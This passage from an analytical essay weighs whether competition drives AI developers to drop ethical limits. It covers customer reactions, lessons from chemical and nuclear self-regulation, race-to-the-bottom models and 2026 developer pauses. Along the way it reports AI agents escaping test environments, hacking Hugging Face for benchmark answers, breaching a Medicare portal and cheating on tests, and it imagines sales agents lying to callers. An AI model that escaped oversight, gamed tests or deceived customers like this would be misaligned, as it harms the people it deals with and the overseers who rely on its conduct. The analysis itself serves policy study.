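If customers punished AI developers for misconduct, we would see canceled contracts, lost users or a fall in market value. The known consequences of the Medicare breach are political. It led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by agencies, and it strengthened the Labor government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. No canceled Australian contract seems to have come to light, although an agency could choose another supplier and leave little public trace.

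This looks more like the response to pollution than to accounting fraud. The victim was a government agency, and a business that used OpenAI's models for bookkeeping had lost nothing. Such a business could also reasonably think its own risk was unchanged, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. But OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Customers might have reacted more strongly to a serious leak, so this case alone can't show whether they ignored the breach because it hurt someone else or because it did little harm.

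Measuring a customer response would be difficult even with good data. The method behind the Karpoff studies requires a traded share price and a known date for the news, so it works poorly for a privately owned developer or for a conglomerate in which one model is a small part of the business. Usage changes with new releases and price cuts as well as with scandals. The effects of refusals on principle are also hard to measure. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands put government business at risk and gave sympathetic customers a reason to choose the company. To find out whether the refusal was profitable, researchers would have to compare both groups, before and after it, with similar customers of rival developers.

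It is also too early to tell whether buyers act on test scores, because Gray Swan's tracker had been public for less than a week by December 5, 2026. Companies have a direct interest in agents that don't cheat them, so they should be more attentive than drivers at a garage. The policy researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield have argued that individual consumers may know too little to reward a safer product. 10a Labs found thousands of altered models in circulation, which suggests that some buyers want the opposite of the tracker's recommendations.

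Buyers who judge an AI company by news coverage can also reach the opposite conclusion from those who judge it by test scores. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested.

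The two measures concern different things because the incidents mostly involved internal or earlier agents. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. If customers punish disclosed misconduct without considering how hard each company searched for it, a developer can best protect its reputation by not searching.

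## Can AI competitors be held to a common floor?

The honest insurer's net handicap may now be as high as $75,000 a year. A common floor, such as an enforced ban on lying, could remove it without relying on customers to find out who lies. Making every serious rival obey the ban is harder than writing it. Other industries have tried several ways of doing this, with very different results.

### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

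Drug companies don't skip safety trials to beat their rivals to market, even though doing so could put them years ahead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and markets, along with self-regulation, make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. This raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. They didn't test this explanation, and they allowed that rushing to be first may simply be a poor strategy in some industries.

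Askell and colleagues argued that market pressure, liability and regulation are all weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for failures is a dangerous way to find out. Liability works poorly when the harm falls on many people who never bought the product, or when it exceeds what the company could pay. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology and may act too slowly, and a company may move to another country.

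A race between developers makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends less on safety can release its system sooner. That lowers its rivals' chances of being first and gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. This argument assumes that being first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it may not be, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, and they warned that this assumption could encourage companies to behave that way.

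### When keeping a limit pays

Suppose two developers each decide whether to train their sales agents not to lie. The invented figures below show one developer's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer drops the limit | $12 million | $6 million |

Each developer earns more when both keep the limit than when both drop it. But whatever the rival does, a developer earns more by dropping the limit, so both drop it and end up with $6 million instead of $10 million. Economists call this a collective action problem. If p is the probability that the rival keeps the limit, keeping it pays only when

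10p + 2(1 − p) > 12p + 6(1 − p)

and no probability satisfies that condition.

Now suppose a regulator fines violators $6 million and catches half of them. The expected fine for dropping the limit is then $3 million, which reduces the bottom row to $9 million and $3 million. Keeping the limit now pays if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to keep it too. If the regulator catches five violators in six, the expected fine rises to $5 million, and keeping the limit pays whatever the rival does.

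The five factors that Askell and colleagues identified as helping rivals cooperate correspond to parts of this calculation:

- High trust means that each developer thinks the other will probably keep the limit, so p is high.
- Shared upside means that both gain a lot when both keep it (the $10 million).
- Low exposure means that a developer loses little by keeping it alone (the $2 million is not much worse than the alternatives).
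- Low advantage means that a developer gains little by exploiting a rival's restraint (the $12 million is not much better than $10 million).
- Shared downside means that both suffer when both drop it (the $6 million is lower).

A fine improves the odds of cooperation by changing the last two factors. The paper suggests several other ways to improve them, including joint safety research, opening more of AI development to outside scrutiny, and correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much rivals' interests conflict. Repeated dealings also help, because a developer that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. But cooperation is harder when competition is close, since a small gain in speed may decide who leads. Very fast progress may also leave no time to retaliate.

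### Aviation and medicine

Aviation shows that competition and rising safety standards can coexist. Hunt (2020) studied how the industry adopts AI and found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. In a summary, Gupta (2020), founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writes that the industry does better to try AI in planning routes and predicting repairs, where mistakes matter less, before using it for flight control. Gupta also stresses that countries need compatible safety standards, because trade and travel depend on their accepting one another's aircraft.

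That last condition gives an aircraft maker a strong reason to meet the standards of every country where it hopes to sell. AI developers have less reason to do so. An airliner has to land at airports where officials can inspect it, but anyone can download a published model in a country that hasn't approved it. Aviation's race to the top was also slow, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

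Medicine relies more on the conscience and training of its members. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- Doctors share the aim of making the patient well and have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers' main duty is to their shareholders.
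- Doctors have a long professional history, including scandals that led to stricter rules. AI developers come from many fields and have no agreed idea of what a good developer is.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes. AI developers must work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires.
- A doctor can lose the license to practice. A software engineer usually doesn't need one.

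Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes made a difference only when organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Mittelstadt therefore proposes, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk AI.

These four advantages aren't always enough. Doctors at competing transplant centers had all of them and still gamed the liver waiting list until a new rule removed the benefit of doing so. Licensing AI engineers might therefore do less than Mittelstadt hoped, unless regulators also remove the reward for misconduct.

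One of the four gaps has narrowed since 2019. Developers can now train a model to follow a specific rule, such as not lying to customers, and count how often it breaks the rule in thousands of staged situations. An inspector can therefore check whether a model follows at least some principles, though this doesn't settle what fairness means.

### A code without penalties

The chemical industry tried to create a common floor without an enforcer. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident hurt the reputation of them all. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies assessed their own progress,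 and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms. Firms were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members by the main measures. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis of changes within each firm, so the study is better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. But a later study of 3,278 plants, which accounted for firms choosing whether to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

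King and Lenox attribute the failure to opportunism. A firm could sign the code, benefit from the program's reputation and skip the expensive work, because outsiders couldn't easily see the difference. The whole industry still cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after the program began. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to non-members.

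The association later added outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King was more hopeful about the reformed program and reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the research he cited came out in 2005, the year outside certification became compulsory, so it can't show what certification achieved.

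Two studies that followed plants until 2010 found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures rather than results. If the certifiers checked mainly procedures, they could approve a plant that followed them all but polluted as much as before.

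### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experts, many from other operators, to review each reactor about every two years and report their criticisms directly to the company's chief executive. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the institute persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

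The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs the institute. According to an account published by the NRC, the commission has the legal duty to check that operators follow federal safety rules. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks a shutdown order as well as embarrassment.

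Safety and reliability improved greatly. The institute's chief executive told a government inquiry in 2010 that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These are the institute's own figures, and because every operator is a member, nobody can compare members with non-members. Operators also had a financial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an institute executive who said that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

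The institute had another advantage that AI developers lack. Government regulation limited competition between its members, so an operator was unlikely to lose customers by sharing its best safety methods. Even this unusually successful program is struggling to recruit startups that, like many AI companies, are under pressure to move quickly. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government program to build new types of reactor had joined the institute's program for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit.

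In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary programs can help govern AI because they draw on the companies' own expertise. The nuclear example supports this when a regulator is ready to act on the experts' findings.

### What AI developers have agreed to

American AI developers have made two rounds of promises to the White House. In the first, 16 companies made eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies meant to keep the commitments until regulation covered much the same issues. Researchers later scored each company on 30 indicators, using information made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

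The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That is a serious weakness if the scores reflect actual security, since anyone who steals a model's weights can train out its ethical limits. But the researchers scored only what companies disclosed, and a company might protect its weights well without explaining how. The scores also don't show whether the companies behaved better than they would have without the commitments. King and Lenox could estimate this for the chemical industry because they had pollution measurements from firms outside the program.

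The second round began on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for the controls, and reviews by company boards, are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may start work before the standards they need are settled.

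The accord has no penalties for missing these deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). This makes it more like the chemical program than the nuclear one.

| Program | Who checks | What a violator risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion, which the association never used | No faster improvement than among non-members |
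| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Discipline by the association | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute and other operators | Higher insurance costs, action by the regulator | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| White House AI accord | An auditor the company hires | No set penalty | Too early to tell |

The threat of regulation could make the accord more effective than its text alone would. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord's terms binding. Companies that expect binding rules have a reason to prepare for them, but also a reason to claim they have made enough progress that the rules are unnecessary.

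The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, but much of it doesn't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare, but developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites these requirements as an example of law raising the floor for all developers together.

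Felstead mainly discusses a legal obstacle to developers raising the floor themselves. Antitrust law forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model could look like a restriction on output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation the law allows. There is good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements, since companies could use them to keep out smaller competitors. Having a government set the standard avoids much of this problem, because the companies don't have to agree among themselves.

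### What makes AI harder to regulate, and what makes it easier

Open weights are probably the biggest difficulty. A rule that makes developers train their models to be honest can't stop other people from undoing that training in published models. A rule for closed models alone would protect people only until open ones caught up, which has recently taken about three months. Governments could forbid publishing models above a certain level of ability, but that would deprive researchers and small companies of useful models, and it would work only if other countries did the same.

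National borders make a common floor harder to enforce, even without open weights. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, but some of their competitors, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, are not. An American insurer that wants an agent without limits can look for one abroad. Askell and colleagues feared that countries would compete for AI companies by offering weaker rules, but they also cited research suggesting that competition between countries can sometimes make rules stricter.

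Rules for products can also miss what developers do in private. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a test that applied only at release would not have covered it.

In other ways, AI should be easier to regulate than chemicals. Responsible Care had about 180 member firms, while the White House accord has six. Members of a small group can more easily notice when one of them stops trying, and each has more to gain from the group's success. The leading developers also share some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's accidents. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government strengthened its case for a law that would presumably also bind OpenAI's competitors.

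Withholding advanced chips is a possible sanction, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them and few companies supply them. Askell and colleagues suggested rewarding responsible developers with early access to the newest computing power. Nvidia, the largest supplier, has signed the accord, but the published summaries include no condition tying its sales to a customer's safety record. Controlling chips would do little about models already in circulation, because removing their limits takes little computing power.

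AI products are also easier to test than chemical plants, because one set of tests covers every copy of a model. Regulators could therefore set a standard for results, such as a maximum rate of deception in staged sales calls, instead of relying on procedures as the chemical code does. They would have to keep the tests secret, as Gray Swan does.

Who chooses the auditor matters. Under the accord, each company hires its own, much as New York drivers choose the garage that tests their car. In Chile, misreporting was lower where vehicle inspectors had no competitors. The government could similarly remove competition among AI auditors by assigning one to each company and collecting the fee itself.

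### Does self-regulation of AI need enforcement?

The lesson from the chemical industry probably applies to AI. Responsible Care failed because firms could benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work, and AI developers can do the same when they sign a voluntary accord. They may be under more pressure to do so than chemical firms, because their rivals are so close behind. But the evidence comes from only a few industries, and the studies of certification show that adding inspectors isn't enough if nobody sets a standard for results.

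Enforcement matters less for limits that customers already want, such as a ban on agents faking their work. A voluntary program that publishes comparable test scores could be enough for these limits. But it would not stop a competitor from quietly dropping a limit that protects people other than the customer, such as a ban on lying to callers.

Governments can punish either the companies that develop AI models or the companies that use them. RAND, a research institute, describes several ways to make developers meet security standards, from legal requirements to an industry group that certifies its members. Under one of these, the government would use only models from developers it had authorized, so the penalty for falling short would be losing government contracts. When an insurer's AI agents lie about flood cover, it may be simpler to punish the insurer. It has a license, an address and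 customers in the country, so its regulator can hold it responsible for what its agents say, whether they run on a closed American model or an altered Chinese one.

To offset the honest insurer's handicap of $75,000 a year, its rival must face at least that much in additional expected penalties. If the regulator catches a dishonest insurer one year in ten, the fine has to be $750,000. If the regulator uses automated test calls and catches it every second year, a fine of $150,000 is enough. These calls cost little, although a dishonest insurer could still try to recognize them and answer them honestly.

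## Does fast competition weed out constrained AI before ethics pays?

A regulator may need years to write and enforce a ban on AI agents that lie. Until then, an honest competitor has to survive without its protection. It loses sales by being honest from the first day, while customers need time to learn whom they can trust.

Suppose a developer refuses to train its sales agents to deceive people. The refusal costs it $3 million a month from the start. It also brings in $5 million a month from customers who trust the developer, but only after a lag of L months. After T months, once the lag is over, the developer's balance in millions of dollars is

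5(T − L) − 3T = 2T − 5L

The balance is positive only when T is greater than 2.5L. With a one-year lag, the developer loses $36 million in the first 12 months, recovers $2 million a month after that, and breaks even after 30 months. If a public test convinces customers within two months, the developer breaks even after five months.

No developer can be sure of lasting 30 months. If its risk of failing is the same every month, the constraint pays on average only when the developer has at least a 60% chance of surviving the lag, because the cost is 60% of the later return. For a one-year lag, the risk of failure can be at most about 4% a month.

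### Trust in a version or in a developer

A leading developer will probably last 30 months, but its models will be replaced sooner. Suppose each model stays on sale for six months and customers' trust in it doesn't carry over to its successor. With a one-year lag, the developer never earns anything from trust and loses $18 million on each model. The constraint would pay only if the lag were shorter than 2.4 months.

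If customers trust the developer instead, the lag occurs only once, and the constraint is profitable after month 30 however many versions the developer has released by then. Real customers probably fall somewhere between the two cases. The cheating rates that Gray Swan published give them some reason to judge a version by its developer, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. But one dishonest version could ruin the developer's reputation and restart the lag for every later version.

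Some of the return can also go to the developer's rivals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported slower AI development in September 2026. He said the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in how responsibly US companies develop AI. That confidence also helps OpenAI's US rivals. If the developer in the example has to share the $5 million equally with one rival, it receives $2.5 million a month and still spends $3 million, so the constraint never pays for itself, however long the developer waits.

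### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will favor AI agents with weak ethical limits even if some developers build good ones. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies give their agents different goals and different limits.
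- Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy models, modify them, imitate successful rivals and reuse training data.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more of the agents that are cheaper or more accurate, or that merely seem more useful.

Hendrycks expects ethical limits to reduce fitness because they remove options. Suppose one company tells its agent "don't break the law" and another tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit crimes that are profitable and easy to hide. It may seldom do so, but when it does, it outperforms the first. For example, if it sells insurance, it might lie about flood cover only to callers who live on hills, because they will probably never make a claim.

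This argument holds only if other people don't react to the extra options. A customer who knows that an agent will cheat whenever it expects not to be caught has good reason to deal with someone else. Frank made the same point about human firms. Hendrycks's agent has a clear advantage only where customers can't tell it from an honest one.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems that learn from data replaced programs like it because they performed better and could do more, although nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. Developers gave up transparency for a very large gain in performance, but the gain from letting an agent lie is far smaller. Some limits have also become stronger under competition, as OpenAI's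 did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 in the bank test.

### What speed changes

Hendrycks points out that the effect of natural selection depends on the number of generations. Most species take thousands of years to change, but AI generations can be very short, so selection could change AI systems quickly.

Imagine that half of all sales agents have an ethical limit and half don't, and that the unconstrained ones spread 2% faster in each generation. After n generations, there are 1.02ⁿ unconstrained agents for every constrained one. The constrained share falls to 10% when that ratio reaches 9, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.02, or about 111 generations. The time this takes depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation:

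| Advantage of unconstrained agents per generation | Generations until the constrained share falls from 50% to 10% | Time at one generation a year | Time at one generation a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,100 | 1,100 years | 92 years |
| 2% | 111 | 111 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 23 | 23 years | 2 years |

Faster competition magnifies an advantage, whichever group has it. If the constrained agents have the 2% advantage, then by the same calculation their share grows from 50% to 90% in 111 generations.

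However, trust takes calendar time to develop, so shorter generations can turn an advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose that, with monthly generations, unconstrained agents spread 3% faster for a year, and that constrained agents then spread 2% faster because customers have come to trust their developer. The constrained share falls from 50% to 41% in the first year and takes until month 30 to return to 50%. But if customers trust only a particular version, and every version is replaced within a month, constrained agents never gain that advantage, and their share drops to 10% in about six years. Slower competition would help in that case, because a version that stayed on sale for five years would have time to recover the share it lost by being honest.

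Luck can also outweigh small advantages, as Kokotajlo noted. Suppose chance events, such as a rival's breakdown or a popular new feature, typically shift the two groups' relative growth by 20% in a generation. An advantage of 2% per generation would then take about 100 generations to outweigh the accumulated luck. This supports Kokotajlo's view that small ethical sacrifices decide the outcome only when competition is extremely intense. The vending machine tests found no reliable yearly gain from lying, so the advantage, if there is one, may be small.

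### A race to build the first powerful AI

Gradual selection needs many generations, but a race can end with a single winner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
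- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

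Consider first a race in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If every team chooses safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds to the danger, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

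s = μ/(en)

This level of safety is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ ≥ en, all teams choose full safety.

The result changes when every team can see that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a gap Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the runner-up must set its own at s − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety at or below that level. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

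When μ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes each of these races more dangerous, and ignorance makes them safer. More rivals usually add danger too, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. To reduce the danger, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and favoring technical approaches in which taking risks gains little.

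The finding about information is compatible with the argument that buyers need public tests to reward honest developers, because the two concern different facts. The race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, whereas buyers need to know how often a model cheats. A tester could publish the cheating rate without revealing how close a developer is to its next breakthrough.

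These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams have uncertain information, feel more enmity toward some rivals than others, and would adjust their safety over time rather than jump straight to an equilibrium. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, so the only penalty for carelessness is the disaster itself. It assumes that safety work only slows a team down, although an AI that its makers can't control may not be much use to them. The 0% in the table depends on the assumption that full safety removes all risk, but no real team could eliminate all risk.

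The model's most important assumption is that being first decides everything, which Askell and colleagues doubted.

### Customers, laws and latecomers

There may be no system that clearly counts as the first powerful AI. Companies already sell AI systems that improve step by step, and customers and laws influence how those systems behave. If this continues, market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI more than the personal morals of whoever leads the field will. Companies that ignore what their customers want usually lose to companies that don't, and there is no obvious reason AI developers would be different.

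This view has exceptions. Training a leading model is so expensive that a few companies may dominate the market with little competition, or a government may take over the work. Developers may also become rich enough to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

The argument is a persuasive reply to the race model because cutting corners is less tempting without a single prize to win. It is less reassuring about ethics. Markets gave New York's drivers the lenient emissions tests they wanted, and a market for AI agents could just as efficiently give insurers agents that lie to callers. Laws would have to protect those callers, but lawmakers work more slowly than developers. The European Union, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk AI for longer than most models stay on sale.

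The history of web browsers shows that early leaders can lose. Mosaic and Netscape Navigator came first, Microsoft's Internet Explorer later dominated, and Google's Chrome then overtook it. As Hendrycks recounts, Internet Explorer was slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack, and people left it even though some websites required it. Microsoft ended it in 2022 and built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome. Something similar may have happened in AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after OpenAI was already established, and by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning" the race, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

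If being first matters less than it seems, a developer risks less by taking extra months for safety. But these latecomers won with products that people preferred, so the cases don't show that a slower and more ethical company would recover. Browsers also don't help to build their successors, whereas Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI models increasingly do, and that this is the main reason AI has advanced much faster since mid-2026. If a lead in AI helps a company gain a larger lead, latecomers could find it much harder to catch up.

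### Pledges that depend on rivals

Developers have treated restraint as dependent on what their rivals do. In 2025, OpenAI added a section on competition to its framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as quoted by AI News. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and disclose the adjustment. It also promised not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry's.

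Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

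Both arguments are reasonable for a single company. A careful developer that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer reasons this way, the first to loosen its standards gives the rest grounds to follow. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the industry doesn't prevent this, because the industry's standards can fall too. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team cuts its safety precautions slightly in response to the others until all run a serious risk.

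A promise that depends on rivals can also raise standards. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This benefit doesn't depend on customers' trust, and it arrives within a hiring season. The developer also keeps it when a model is replaced. This fits the experiments in which responsible employers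 attracted cheaper or better workers.

But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. He also objects that Anthropic's success draws other companies into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Amodei concedes part of this, acknowledging that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

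### Pauses made alone

Competition does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In early August it slowed the development of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Its own framework required stronger safeguards in that case. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold after the pause.

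Anthropic, which had withdrawn its promise to pause, did not pause. A few days earlier it had said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still had a framework requiring it to slow down, and it did so. This is too little evidence to show that written promises work, since OpenAI had also just had the more serious incident.

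OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company said it would not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This overhead is twice the alignment tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. OpenAI could afford it partly because the system covers only its riskiest work.

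The next pause was broader. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then also halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It set two conditions for resuming: proof that it had closed the gap, and further attempts by its own testers to break the system. Training restarted on October 1, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. (KSL dates the incident to September 2, which would make the interval four weeks instead of 11 days.)

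Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Not pausing could have hurt the company more. It had already lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. A second serious breakout could also have led to stricter laws. OpenAI may therefore have slowed down partly out of self-interest, as we would expect from the net handicap when misconduct is visible and staff object to it.

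A shortage of computing power may also have made slowing down cheaper. In September, OpenAI had so little to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position can profitably use some of the computing power it saves on training.

In November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead,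 and OpenAI's 11 days were about an eighth.

These delays show that leading companies can sustain restraint for weeks at a time. They provide little evidence about whether a company could hold back for the 30 months in the payback example, or whether a small developer without Anthropic's revenue could do the same.

Anthropic's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition quickly removes cautious developers. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission, yet it was ahead in September. Seven months earlier, however, it had withdrawn its promise to pause. Its success could mean that a cautious company can still compete, or that a company has to drop the promises that would hold it back most in order to stay ahead.

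### Who should set the pace?

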